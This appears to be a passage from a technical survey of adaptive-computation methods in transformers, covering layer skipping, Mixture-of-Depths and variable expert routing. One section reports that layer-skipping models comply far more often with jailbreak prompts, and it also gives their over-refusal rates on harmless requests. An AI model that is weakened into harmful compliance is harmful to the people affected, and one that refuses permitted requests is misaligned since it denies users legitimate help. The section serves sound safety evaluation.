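If every token in a text skips the same layers, no later token needs the missing cache entries. *FiRST* (2024) trains a router at each layer to decide whether the whole input sequence skips that layer. *VALSE* (Zhang, 2026) adds an explicit difficulty score, calculated from the first few layers, which the later gates use to set the depth. In a 12-layer prototype that classified film reviews, the gates did not vary depth with difficulty (correlation −0.017), and Zhang says the idea has not yet been validated.

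*Skip a Layer or Loop it?* also allows layers to repeat. For each maths problem, a search tried different sequences of a model's existing layers. It found a shorter sequence that also gave the right answer for 71.9% of the problems the model already solved, and one that corrected the answer for 34.0% of those it got wrong. Because the search could check many sequences against the right answers, some of these successes may be lucky guesses, as with the best-of-seven classifiers in Kaya and colleagues' overthinking test. The paper also trains a small network to choose a sequence in advance, and reports higher accuracy than the ordinary model on maths benchmarks, often with fewer layers.

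### Do newer models leave less to skip?

Wei and colleagues tested whether current models can exit early without a retrofit. Their adaptability score combines the share of layers that an exit would skip with the similarity of the exit layer's output to the final layer's. For an exit after layer ℓ of L,

A = S^α × ((L − ℓ)/L)^(1−α)

Here S is the cosine similarity rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and α sets the balance between the two parts. An exit halfway through with S = 0.72 and α = 0.5 scores √(0.72 × 0.5) = 0.6. The model's score is the average over all possible exit layers.

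The scale is narrower than it looks. With α = 0.5 and 32 layers, a model whose intermediate outputs all matched the final one would score about 0.67. If the rescaling maps a cosine of 0 to S = 0.5, a model whose intermediate outputs had no similarity to the final one would still score 0.47. The published scores range from 0.35 to 0.59.

Wei and colleagues also ran an oracle test. For each token, they ran the whole model, compared every layer's vocabulary scores with the final layer's, and used the prediction from the earliest layer whose scores were similar enough to pass a threshold. They chose the threshold that skipped the most layers while losing no more than about five points of accuracy. Each pair of accuracies in the table shows the full model first, then early exit.

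| Model | Score | MMLU accuracy | Layers skipped | GSM8K accuracy | Layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.52 | 41% → 38% | 4.69% | 21% → 17% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.46 | 54% → 52% | 0.18% | 37% → 33% | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.47 | 76% → 73% | 0.32% | 85% → 82% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.36 | 24% → 24% | 0% | 53% → 53% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.51 | 41% → 39% | 0.10% | 54% → 51% | 0.62% |
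| OSS-20B | 0.59 | 74% → 69% | 7.26% | 61% → 57% | 4.48% |

Even the 4.69% for Llama2-7B is only one and a half of its 32 layers, and most of the newer models could skip almost no layers. Wei and colleagues attribute the decline across generations to better training, which leaves fewer redundant layers.

The evidence for a steady decline is weaker. OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, skipped the most layers and had the highest score. It is a mixture-of-experts model, a type that Wei and colleagues found in a separate comparison to be less suited to early exits. Within the Qwen family, the score rose from 0.36 for Qwen2 to 0.41 for Qwen2.5 and 0.51 for Qwen3. The decline is clearest between Llama 2 and Llama 3.

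The accuracy figures are also rough. Each test used 100 prompts, so a five-point loss is only five answers, and a few changed answers could move the threshold. Qwen2-7B scored 24% on MMLU, no better than guessing, so its early-exit results tell us little. Llama3-8B scored 54% in these tests but 66.5% in Elhoushi and colleagues' tests, so the prompts or the scoring probably lowered some models' scores.

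The oracle test also does not find the largest possible saving. It requires a layer's scores for the whole vocabulary to resemble the final layer's, although matching the top token would be enough to produce the same text. In the LayerSkip example, a perfect rule based only on the top token could have saved about 26% on Llama1-7B. However, the test runs every layer for every token, so it avoids the errors that missing cache entries would cause in a real system.

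There is better evidence that longer training makes the middle layers harder to read. Wei and colleagues compared Pythia-12B at different stages of training and found that its middle layers became less like its last one. Elhoushi and colleagues trained a small model on three different amounts of text, and its middle-layer perplexity rose sharply with more text unless they also trained the exits. But an early exit needs a middle layer that the output matrix can read, whereas a token that skips a middle layer can still pass through the last ones. The retest is therefore more relevant to early exits than to FlexiDepth or GateSkip.

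It also leaves out the gains that retrofits aim for, because the models in the table were not trained to exit early. LayerSkip training raised Llama3-8B's score from 0.46 to 0.54, above that of Llama2-7B without such training, but it also caused the six-point loss on MMLU.

### Skipping layers can weaken refusals

FlexiDepth's MMLU score does not indicate how it responded when Li and Harris asked it for harmful help. They used several sets of harmful requests, some with jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safety training), and a separate model judged the complete answers. SafeDepth is their own system, and DiffSkip is a retrofit that skips only feed-forward steps.

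| | Full model | FlexiDepth | DiffSkip | SafeDepth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, WildJailbreak | 8.3% | 41.7% | 31.3% | 30.2% |
| Unsafe answers, HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | 9.0% | 55.4% | 45.6% | 25.3% |
| Unsafe answers, StrongREJECT | 0.3% | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| Refusals of harmless requests, XSTest | 4.4% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 4.0% |

FlexiDepth and DiffSkip gave more unsafe answers and also refused more harmless requests, so they had not simply become more compliant. A skipping rule that does well on speed and ordinary accuracy can still fail badly on safety.

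Running more layers did not consistently help. When FlexiDepth ran every layer only while reading the prompt, unsafe answers on WildJailbreak fell from 41.7% to 9.6%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 12.0% to 27.6%. Running every layer only while writing the answer reduced unsafe answers on WildJailbreak to just 36.4% and raised them on HarmBench without the jailbreaks from 11.9% to 13.2%. Running every layer in both phases brought the model close to its original behaviour, with 7.6% unsafe answers on WildJailbreak and 7.2% refusals of harmless requests.

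Li and Harris then restored one layer at a time during prompt processing, which adds the same amount of computation each time. Restoring layer 18 or 20 cut unsafe answers from 50.0% to 21.9%. Restoring layer 23 cut them only to 46.9%, and restoring layer 32 made no difference. These percentages are all multiples of 1/32, so the test may have used only 32 prompts. If so, restoring layer 23 reduced the number of unsafe answers by one, compared with nine for layer 18 or 20.

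The model often answers a harmful request even when its internal vectors mark the request as harmful. A simple classifier applied to the vectors at layer 16 separated harmful from harmless prompts well (0.946, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Yet of 200 harmful prompts, 62 registered as harmful at layer 20 and still got a harmful answer. Skipping one later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in six cases, but the model still refused in 170 others.

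SafeDepth changes individual skipping decisions, generates the whole answer again, and trains the router to favor changes that made the answer safe. The resulting model is safer than FlexiDepth but still gives over three times as many unsafe answers on WildJailbreak as the full model. Its MMLU score is 58.8%, eight points below the full model's.

Unsafe answers also use more computation because they are longer than refusals. On WildJailbreak, the full model generated 123 tokens per answer on average and FlexiDepth generated 358. FlexiDepth skipped layers on many of those tokens, but its complete answers still took 78% more arithmetic than the full model's.

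## Mixture-of-Depths: choosing which tokens a layer processes

In *Mixture-of-Depths*, Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024) trained language models from the start with layers that process only some of the tokens, whereas a retrofit such as GateSkip adapts an already trained model to skip some of its layers. In each of these selective layers, a router scores every token in the sequence, and the layer processes a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones. The rest follow the residual connection to the next layer unchanged, and later layers may still process them.

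The router is a single vector of learned weights, w, and the score of token i is rᵢ = w·xᵢ. If the layer's capacity is C tokens, then

- xᵢ_next = xᵢ + rᵢ · fᵢ(X) when rᵢ is among the C highest scores in the sequence
- xᵢ_next = xᵢ otherwise

Here f is the correction from attention and the feed-forward network together, and X is the set of selected tokens. Selected tokens attend only to one another, so later tokens cannot attend to a skipped token at that layer.

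The layer multiplies the correction by the router's score so that the router gets a gradient even though the selection is all-or-nothing, as in a mixture-of-experts layer. If the correction improves the prediction, training raises the score, which makes the router more likely to select similar tokens.

### What a capacity of one eighth saves

With 2,048 tokens and a capacity of one eighth, 256 tokens pass through the layer and 1,792 go around it.

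| Work in one layer | All tokens | 256 tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens through the feed-forward network | 2,048 | 256 | 1/8 |
| Query–key comparisons | 4,194,304 | 65,536 | 1/64 |
| Tokens with entries in the KV cache | 2,048 | 256 | 1/8 |

Attention computation falls by a larger fraction than feed-forward computation because attention compares pairs of tokens. The causal mask roughly halves the number of comparisons with or without token skipping. Raposo and colleagues got the best results by alternating Mixture-of-Depths layers with ordinary ones. Each pair of layers then does as much feed-forward computation as 1.125 ordinary layers instead of 2, a reduction of 44%, and the KV cache shrinks by the same proportion. The missing cache entries cause fewer problems than in CALM because the model is trained without them.

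A fixed capacity also suits the hardware, because chips work most efficiently when the compiler knows the array sizes in advance and can plan memory and divide up the multiplications. If the number of tokens in a layer could vary, a program with fixed arrays would have to reserve space for the worst case or drop tokens when the space ran out. During training, a Mixture-of-Depths layer always processes 256 tokens, although which tokens it processes can change.

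The same property limits how far the method can adapt. It can shift computation between tokens within a text, but it can't give a hard text more computation than an easy one of the same length. For example, the layer processes 256 tokens from a nursery rhyme and 256 from a mathematical proof of equal length.

Later designs loosen this limit or apply it differently. For image tokens in models that process pictures and text, *Sparsity-Adaptive Mixture-of-Depth for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaces the fixed share with one that adapts to the content. *AVERT* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the paper that retested FlexiDepth, lets the user set an average depth for each request. With a 50% budget in a 32-layer model, one token can use 12 layers and another 20. A hard request still gets more computation only if the user asks for it, and accuracy dropped at low budgets. On GSM8K,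 Llama-3.1-8B scored 42.5% at the full budget and 2.0% at a 40% budget.

### Competing with tokens that don't exist yet

The router can rank every token during training because the whole text is available, but during generation the model must process each token before the later ones exist. Suppose a layer processes only the two highest-scoring tokens in a text, and the first two tokens score 0.6 and 0.3. Both are in the top two so far, but if the next two score 0.7 and 0.9, the layer should have skipped the first two.

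Raposo and colleagues tested two remedies. The first is an auxiliary loss that trains the router's score, after a sigmoid, to be above 0.5 for selected tokens and below 0.5 for the rest. During generation, the layer processes a token if its score is above 0.5. This loss affected the language-modelling objective by about 0.2% to 0.3%. The second remedy is a small separate network that receives the same input as the router and predicts whether the token would be selected. No gradient flows from this network into the rest of the model, so it does not affect the language-modelling objective.

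The paper gives the accuracy of these predictions as 99% in one place and above 97% in another. When a layer selects 256 of 2,048 tokens, always predicting "skip" would be right 87.5% of the time. For a text of that length, 97% accuracy means about 61 wrong decisions per layer, and 99% means about 20. Even so, replacing the ranking with predictions barely changed the loss on 256,000 held-out sequences.

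Other groups found the switch to causal routing more damaging. *MoMa* (Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) combined Mixture-of-Depths with mixture-of-experts layers in a model of text and images. Adding Mixture-of-Depths raised the saving in training computation relative to an ordinary model from 3.7 to 4.2 times. But under causal routing, the combined model did worse than the version without Mixture-of-Depths because it was more sensitive to routing errors.

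The size of the pool from which tokens are selected may matter too. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation*, studied expert-choice routing, in which each expert picks its own tokens. When experts chose from about 2,000 tokens at a time, the loss was 2.874 in training and 2.910 on new text with a causal rule. With 512,000 tokens, the losses were 2.840 and 2.843. In a large pool, a single token barely changes the cut-off score, so a fixed threshold works almost as well as a ranking. Sun and colleagues set their threshold from a running average of past cut-offs.

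Generation also removes the fixed array sizes. The model processes one new token per sequence at each step, and the number of tokens routed through a given layer varies. With one sequence, the chip reads a routed layer's weights on about one step in eight. With 16 sequences and independent decisions, the chance that no token uses the layer is (7/8)¹⁶, or 12%, so the chip reads the weights on 88% of steps. The smaller KV cache still reduces memory traffic, but most of the saving from not reading weights is lost.

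### Results at equal training computation

Raposo and colleagues trained ordinary and Mixture-of-Depths models with 60 million to 3 billion parameters, using the same three computation budgets for both: 6 × 10¹⁸, 2 × 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOPs. A larger model can be trained on less text with the same computation, so each budget has a best model size. Comparing Mixture-of-Depths with the best ordinary model also tests it against the simpler option of using a smaller network for every token.

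The best Mixture-of-Depths models improved the training objective by up to 1.5%. They had more parameters than the best ordinary models but used about as many FLOPs per pass, so the saving improved quality rather than speed. A smaller version with 220 million parameters slightly outperformed the best ordinary model, which was the same size, and ran each training step over 60% faster. It took more steps, so total training time was about the same. According to the abstract, generation can also be more than 50% faster, but the generation experiments compare FLOPs rather than time.

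Results improved gradually as capacity was reduced from 95% to 12.5%, then worsened below that. Routing at every layer also gave worse results than routing at every other layer.

As a control, Raposo and colleagues replaced the router's scores with random numbers. Loss was far worse than with learned routing or an ordinary model. *Learning to Skip for Language Modeling* (2023) had likewise found that learned gates outperformed random ones with the same amount of computation. The choice of tokens therefore matters, although the best tokens to process are not necessarily the difficult ones.

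The advantage over ordinary models is less settled. In small models, *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers* (2025) found that learned gates gave no better balance of loss and computation than training with fewer layers. In *X-MoD*, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) did find a benefit when they retested the original design with a causal threshold. The table shows validation loss at equal training computation. The first column is the average number of parameters each token uses.

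| Parameters used per token | Ordinary model | Mixture-of-Depths | Mixture-of-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 556 million | 2.773 | 2.692 | 2.564 |
| 936 million | 2.635 | 2.570 | 2.445 |
| 1.65 billion | 2.531 | 2.502 | 2.367 |

Mixture-of-Depths outperformed the ordinary model at every size, but its lead shrank from 0.081 to 0.029. Mixture-of-experts models gained much more, though they had one advantage in the comparison, with three to four times as many total parameters. At the middle size, Mixture-of-Depths trained 12% faster than the ordinary model and processed validation text 4% faster, but used 45% more memory.

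Dong and colleagues' own design puts many routed layers between the ordinary ones. Without a correction, consecutive routers chose mostly the same tokens (81% overlap), and the loss was 2.657, worse than the ordinary model's 2.635. Lowering the scores of recently selected tokens cut the overlap to 15% and the loss to 2.476. Another version had an overlap of 1.9%, below the 6.7% expected from random choice, and virtually every token passed through at least one layer in each group of 32. This even spread suggests that the gain comes largely from having more parameters to choose from, and little from giving hard tokens more computation.

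### Which tokens get through

Raposo and colleagues' evidence on difficulty is preliminary. Tokens that passed through more layers tended to have higher-entropy predictions but, as with the coin toss, high entropy does not show that more layers would help. In *Learning to Skip for Language Modeling*, the tokens that skipped most were mainly function words and endings such as "and", "to" and "ing", while words such as "Paris" skipped less.

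A token's score also has to reflect how useful the token is to other tokens, as GateSkip's high gate values for the opening marker suggested. Raposo and colleagues suggest routing queries separately from keys and values, so that other tokens could attend to a token that the layer does not update.

### Norm-agnostic residual networks

The residual connection also complicates skipping. Every layer adds a correction to the token's vector, so the vector usually grows longer with depth. A correction of length 1, at right angles to a vector of length 1, turns it by 45 degrees. The same correction turns a vector of length 10 by only 6 degrees. Most transformers also rescale the vector before each layer processes it, so the layer cannot directly adjust its correction to the vector's original length. When tokens have skipped different numbers of layers, their vectors can have quite different lengths,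 and the same correction affects them differently.

*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) fixes this by storing a vector's length separately from its direction. The network removes any part of a layer's output that points along the current vector, rescales the rest to a standard length and multiplies it by αm. The layer learns α, which sets its maximum effect, and a small gate computes m, between 0 and 1, from the token's direction. The layer then turns the vector by arctan(αm), whatever its length.

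This angle is available before the layer runs, so the network can use it to decide whether to skip. The score is the angle as a share of the layer's maximum:

score = arctan(αm) / arctan(α)

If α = 0.5 and m = 0.2, the layer would turn the vector by 5.7 degrees out of a possible 26.6, which gives a score of 0.21. This is below a threshold of 0.3, so the token would skip the layer. A learned vector, the same for every token at that layer, replaces the missing output.

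The engineer sets a target skip rate. During training, a controller raises the threshold when too few tokens skip and lowers it when too many do. Whether a token skips depends only on its own score, which avoids the causality problem. The target applies to a whole batch rather than to each sequence, so a hard text can use more layers than an easy one.

Every feed-forward layer (here a mixture-of-experts layer) has its own threshold and meets the target separately. Doing the same for attention raised the loss substantially, so all attention layers share one threshold and only their average has to meet the target. At high skip rates, several attention layers then processed very few tokens. Equal rates therefore probably raised the loss by forcing skips in the layers that the model relies on most while preserving computation in layers that it hardly uses. Removing a few attention layers for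 every token might also achieve part of the saving, as Figliolia and Millidge suggest.

As in FlexiDepth, tokens that skip attention still write their keys and values to the cache so that later tokens can attend to them. *vSkipper* (2026), a system for serving layer-skipping models, requires this. As a result, the cache stays at full size and each skip saves less arithmetic. When Dong and colleagues let skipped tokens supply keys and values in their design, the loss rose from 2.427 to 2.564 at equal training computation. But because of the extra arithmetic, that model trained on less than half as much text, so the test does not show that these keys and values are useless.

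Figliolia and Millidge tested skipping in models that have about 900 million parameters and use about 150 million of them for each token. They used the computation that skipping saved to train on more text, keeping total computation fixed.

| Target skip rate | Training tokens | Loss | Parameters used per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0 billion | 2.388 | 156 million |
| 10% | 54.9 billion | 2.387 | 143 million |
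| 20% | 60.9 billion | 2.388 | 131 million |
| 30% | 68.3 billion | 2.400 | 118 million |
| 40% | 77.9 billion | 2.406 | 106 million |

Up to 20%, the differences are within the noise. The model then uses 16% fewer parameters per token without increasing the loss, provided that 22% more training text is available. This test is stricter than Raposo and colleagues' because the total number of parameters stays the same.

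In a comparison with fixed training text, 40% skipping raised the norm-agnostic model's loss by 0.039. It raised the loss of a version with ordinary residual connections and a learned router by 0.088, more than twice as much. The paper gives 0.106 for the ordinary version because it measures from the norm-agnostic model's loss without skipping, which was 0.019 lower.

The new residual connection also helps even without skipping, especially in deep models. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, it raised accuracy from 50.8% to 51.7% with 18 layers and from 51.5% to 53.4% with 40 layers.

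Some tokens went through only a few layers and others through nearly all of them. Figliolia and Millidge interpret this as the model using more computation on more complex tokens. At high skip rates, the number of layers per token followed a bell curve. Unrelated yes-or-no decisions at each layer would produce a similar curve, so the curve alone is weak evidence that depth depends on difficulty.

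### When a soft gate saves work

The gate m is soft, but the network already applies the threshold during training, so the other layers learn to work with skipped ones. Mohammed (2026), in *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers*, leaves the hard decision until after training. The method, Token-Selective Attention, computes

h_next = h + (1 − p)F(h)

where a small router sets p between 0 and 1 for each token and layer. As with other soft weighting, F always runs, so training skips nothing.

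Mohammed reports saving 22.8% of "token-layer operations" in a six-layer model with 4.9 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare, while loss rose only from 1.442 to 1.448. But the savings figure counts a correction applied at 73% strength as 27% of a layer saved, even though the whole layer ran. The routers start with p at about 0.27 and averaged 0.274 after training, so the same calculation would show a saving of about 22% before any training. The average changed more on other data, rising to 0.66 on a symbol-copying task and falling to 0.17 on Wikipedia text.

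The same problem affects a comparison with early exit, in which Token-Selective Attention had 0.7% lower loss at the same "active fraction". The early-exit model's fraction reflects layers that tokens actually skipped, whereas Token-Selective Attention's is an average of soft weights.

To save actual computation, Mohammed applies a threshold when the trained model runs. Tokens with p above 0.5 skip the feed-forward network, but attention still runs for every token. The threshold changes the model's output, because a correction that was scaled to 40% in training is dropped and one scaled to 60% is applied in full. SkipNet lost much of its accuracy when gates trained with soft values switched to hard decisions at test time.

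On a laptop chip with 64 sequences in a batch, a forward pass took 110.7 milliseconds, compared with 113.2 for the ordinary model, a speedup of 2.3%. At the average gate value from the Wikipedia experiment, the speedup disappeared. Smaller batches gave no speedup, because coordinating the processors took more time than the reduced arithmetic saved.

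## Top-p routing: letting the router choose how many experts to use

A Mixture-of-Depths layer picks which tokens to process and skips the rest. If each expert in a mixture-of-experts layer picks its own tokens, a token may be picked by several experts or by none. Zhou, Lei and colleagues built such a layer in *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing* (2022), two years before Mixture-of-Depths.

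### Experts that pick their tokens

Suppose a batch has n tokens, the layer has e experts, and each token should get c experts on average. Each expert then takes the k tokens with the highest router scores for it, where

k = n × c / e

With 1,024 tokens, 64 experts and c = 2, every expert takes 32 tokens. The total work is fixed and the load is even, so training needs no load-balancing loss. The number of experts per token still varies. In a trained model with 64 experts, most tokens got one or two, 23% got three or four, and about 3% got more than four.

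Zhou and colleagues tested how much this variation helps by capping the number of experts per token. Because the average was two, a cap of two gave practically every token exactly two experts. Average accuracy on 11 language tasks fell from 84.0% to 83.2% with this cap, while a cap of three did not reduce accuracy. Ordinary top-2 routing scored 82.2%, so less than half of the method's 1.8-point gain came from varying the number of experts. The method's even load also saved time. Each training step took 20% longer with top-2 routing because it had to wait for the busiest expert.

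Expert choice has the same causality problem as Mixture-of-Depths because each expert compares a token with later ones. It also works poorly with the small batches common in text generation. Sun and colleagues avoid both problems by using a fixed threshold.

### Adding experts until the probabilities reach p

Huang, An and colleagues (2024), in *Harder Tasks Need More Experts*, let each token's router probabilities set its number of experts. The layer takes experts in descending order of probability and stops when their sum reaches a threshold p. This is top-p routing, and it needs no other tokens. With p = 0.7:

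| Router probabilities | Running total | Experts that run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.50, 0.75 | 2 |
| 0.25, 0.22, 0.20, 0.18, 0.15 | 0.25, 0.47, 0.67, 0.85 | 4 |

As in *MASKerade*, the layer weights each expert's output by its original probability, without rescaling.

The prediction loss does not penalize the use of more experts. Running more of them often lowers the loss, and the router can do this by making its probabilities more even. With 16 experts, equal probabilities and p = 0.5, eight experts would run for every token. Huang and colleagues therefore add the entropy of the router's probabilities, −Σ Pᵢ log Pᵢ, to the training loss with a weight of 0.0001. The first token in the table has an entropy of 1.28 and the second 1.59, close to the maximum of 1.61 for five experts. The number of experts, like the number of steps in ACT, has zero gradient almost everywhere,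 so the penalty uses entropy as a smooth substitute.

Training also uses a load-balancing loss, which is compatible with the entropy penalty because the router can concentrate each token's probability on a few experts while favoring different experts for different tokens.

### More experts for harder benchmarks

Huang and colleagues trained models with 24 layers and 16 experts per layer on 100 billion tokens, using p = 0.4 for the top-p model.

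| Test | Top-1 | Top-2 | Top-p | Experts per token with top-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 67.3% | 68.1% | 68.1% | 1.72 |
| HellaSwag (plausible endings) | 42.3% | 43.9% | 44.3% | not given |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 39.5% | 40.4% | 39.9% | 1.73 |
| CommonsenseQA | 30.3% | 32.1% | 33.6% | 1.74 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 23.0% | 23.3% | 25.6% | 1.87 |
| Average accuracy | 40.5% | 41.6% | 42.3% | |

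Nearly all of the 0.7-point gain over top-2 comes from CommonsenseQA and BIG-Bench Hard. Across WinoGrande and the four tests with counts, the model averaged 1.76 experts per token. This is 12% less expert computation than top-2, but only about 9% fewer parameters per token, because attention still runs in full. Early in training, the model used more than two experts per token, so the saving came only later. Huang and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable in training efficiency.

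The model used the most experts on BIG-Bench Hard, the test that most needs multi-step reasoning, and its accuracy also improved the most there. This is the paper's best evidence that the extra experts were used where they helped. However, the model used only 9% more experts on BIG-Bench Hard than on PIQA, and the experiments did not include a control that randomly assigns the same expert counts to tokens, which Wu and colleagues later used for looped models.

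The results for individual tokens are harder to interpret. Among tokens that appeared at least 10,000 times in a sample of the training data, those with the most experts included "tr", "eq", "mu" and "frac", while "to", "that" and "and" had the fewest. Only 10 of the 100 tokens with the most experts were complete words, compared with 51 of the 100 with the fewest. Huang and colleagues suggest that fragments need more experts because their meaning is ambiguous. For example, "tr" could begin "tree", "train" or "trouble". This explanation fits "frac" less well, because "frac" is mostly a command for typesetting fractions, and the next token is easy to predict, since it is almost always an opening brace.

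The number of experts also fell with depth, from up to four in the bottom layer to one in the top layer. Huang and colleagues connect this with overthinking, since a simpler top layer is less likely to worsen a good early prediction.

In *DTop-p MoE*, Jin, Peng and colleagues (2025) found the opposite pattern in a larger model with 64 experts per layer. Their version adjusts p after every batch to keep the average at eight experts, and each layer learns how sharp its router's probabilities should be. The first three layers settled at about one expert per token, and the last four used more than eight. With a fixed p, the same architecture used at least eight in the first layers. A layer's expert count therefore depends partly on how its router scales its scores, so a high count is weak evidence that the layer needs more computation.

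Fixed top-p also did little for accuracy in these tests. It averaged 49.3% on 13 benchmarks, compared with 49.0% for top-8 routing, and often used more than eight experts. At p = 0.40, it used over 12 for most of training. The adjusted version reached 50.9% with an average of eight experts. Part of this gain comes from the learned sharpness, which also improved top-8 routing, but the adjusted version still scored higher than top-8 routing with learned sharpness.

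### Hard tokens or interchangeable experts

Top-p routing is meant to run more experts on hard tokens, but it can also run more when several experts would do equally well, because both situations can flatten the router's probabilities. Suppose a router gives one expert a probability of 0.80, so that with p = 0.7 only that expert runs. If the layer had two identical copies of that expert, the router could give each 0.40, and both would run, even though the token would be no harder and the second copy would add nothing. *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) describes a related problem, in which a router may fail to find the appropriate expert when several play similar roles.

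Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, tested how much the choice of experts matters. They took correct solutions that Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128 experts per layer, had written to hard maths problems. For each token, they tried 32 other sets of eight experts in the last layer, drawn at random from the router's 32 highest-scoring experts, with higher-scoring experts more likely to be drawn. They compared the probabilities that the model gave to the next token in the solution.

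| Average probability with the other sets | Share of tokens | With the router's set | With the best set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 78.7% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 50% to 90% | 14.3% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| 50% or below | 6.9% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

For nearly four-fifths of tokens, the choice hardly mattered. If the router's probabilities are flat for any of these tokens, top-p routing uses extra experts with almost no benefit.

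On the hardest tokens, a different set of the same size could raise the probability by 20 points. The router's set was the best of the 33 only 0.8% of the time, below the 3% expected by chance. It was in the top ten 37% of the time, compared with 30% by chance. These tokens may therefore need different experts rather than more. The 20-point gap is an upper limit, because picking the best set required knowing the next token. The experiment always used eight experts, so it does not rule out a benefit from using more.

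Sharper probabilities on hard tokens can improve accuracy. Ordinary training does not directly link a router's scores to the loss on each token. In *Cross-Entropy Guided Routing in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Nahshan, Daniel and colleagues (2026) added a training term that sharpens the weights of the selected experts when a token's loss is high and flattens them when it is low. This is the reverse of the pattern that top-p routing relies on. With the number of experts fixed, the term raised a Granite model's average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests by 2.1 points over fine-tuning with a frozen router. *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that, in a small multimodal model that classifies emotions, spreading the routing over an effective 3.25 experts instead of 1.88 made no significant difference to accuracy.

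### ProbMoE: training the number of experts

Top-p routing sets p by hand and trains the number of experts only indirectly. *ProbMoE* instead gives each expert its own probability of being included and allows any set of experts within a size range. The probability of a set is the product of its members' inclusion probabilities and the other experts' exclusion probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities of all allowed sets sum to one.

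Suppose three experts have inclusion probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and a token may use one or two of them. Pairs then have 60% of the total probability. If the second expert's probability rises to 0.7, the share for pairs rises to 67%. Because this share changes smoothly with the inclusion probabilities, training can adjust how many experts a token uses as well as which ones.

During training, the layer draws a set of experts at random and runs only those. The gradient calculation replaces the hard choice of each expert with its inclusion probability, meaning its overall chance of being selected. This is a form of straight-through estimation. After training, the layer uses the most probable set within the size limits, which contains the experts with inclusion probabilities above 0.5 unless there are too many or too few of them.

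*ProbMoE* fine-tuned OLMoE, which normally runs eight routed experts per layer, and Qwen1.5-MoE, which normally runs four. The table compares variable expert counts with ProbMoE at the normal fixed count.

| Task | OLMoE: experts used | Change in score | Qwen1.5-MoE: experts used | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 80% | −1.8 | 75% | −4.3 |
| Law | 84.5% | 0.0 | 75% | +2.7 |
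| Translation | 82% | +0.4 | 75% | +3.2 |

The law and translation scores come from 100 answers each, graded by another language model, so small changes in them mean little. The maths test has 1,319 questions, and both models got worse on it. Having fewer experts hurt maths the most, which makes it the hardest task if difficulty means how much a task benefits from extra computation, yet maths received the fewest experts in OLMoE.

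Qwen1.5-MoE used exactly 75% of its usual experts, or three out of four, on all three tasks, so the number may hardly have varied. In *DynaMoE* (Gülmez, 2026), the number of experts cannot vary except when scores tie. The method runs the experts whose scores exceed a chosen percentile of the token's own scores, and the same number of experts always lies above a given percentile.

In another test, OLMoE could use between four and eight experts on maths. ProbMoE scored 44.5% with an average of 5.0 experts. A conventional model trained with eight experts scored 38.6% under the same rule, with about the same average. Training with variable counts therefore made the model better at working with fewer experts, but ProbMoE scored higher, at 50.2%, with a fixed eight. The comparison doesn't show whether varying the number helped, because it didn't include a model trained with exactly five experts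 for every token.

### Is a rare token a hard one?

In a sample of 656,000 tokens, ProbMoE used gradually fewer experts as tokens became more common. *LD-MoLE* (2025), which routes tokens among small add-on experts, found a similar trend among the 200 most common tokens in its data and presents it as evidence that harder tokens need more experts.

A token's rarity can differ from its difficulty, because a layer processes the current token to help predict the next one. The fragment "Reykja" is rare, but "vik" almost always follows it, whereas almost anything can follow a common token such as a full stop. The router also trains on fewer examples of rare tokens, so its probabilities for them may be flat because it has learned little about which experts suit them.

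The examples in *ProbMoE* do not fit a simple rule based on rarity either. The tokens that get the most experts include the newline, the colon and the question mark, which are all very common. Those that get the fewest include "Meat" and "downward". *ProbMoE* attributes this to context, since the meaning of a colon depends on the text around it. That may be right, but uncertainty about what follows would also explain the examples. A direct test would remove one expert from rare tokens and from common tokens, and compare how much the loss rises.

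### When the experts sit on different chips

Large models spread their experts over many chips. At each mixture-of-experts layer, the system sends every token's vector to the chips that hold its experts, then combines the results. With top-2 routing, 1,000 tokens always create 2,000 expert computations, and only their distribution over the chips varies. With top-p routing, the total also varies, so the operator must reserve memory for batches that need unusually many computations. Jin and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen p can exhaust memory late in training. Each additional expert may also require sending the token's vector to another chip.

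A layer finishes only when its slowest chip does, so a small imbalance in work between chips can cancel the saving. Huang and colleagues' model does 12% less expert work than top-2. If its busiest chip has 14% more work than average, the layer takes as long as a perfectly balanced top-2 layer.

Controlling the average does not prevent slow batches. Li points out that difficult tokens can cluster in the same small batch or request, so a service can meet its average budget and still miss its limit on the slowest responses.

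Batched decoding also limits how much top-p routing reduces weight reads, as it does with Mixture-of-Depths. Suppose the router chooses among 16 experts independently for each of 64 sequences, with every expert equally likely. At 1.76 experts per token, the chance that a given expert goes unused is about 0.06%, compared with 0.02% at two experts per token, so the chips read practically all the weights either way. With a single sequence, top-p routing would reduce expert weight reads by 12%.

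Huang and colleagues measured efficiency during text generation in experts per token, not in seconds. The inference procedure published in *ProbMoE* reserves the maximum number of expert slots for every token and sets the unused weights to zero, so it saves computation only if the software skips the slots with zero weight. LongCat-Flash also keeps the number of slots fixed but fills some of them with zero-computation experts.

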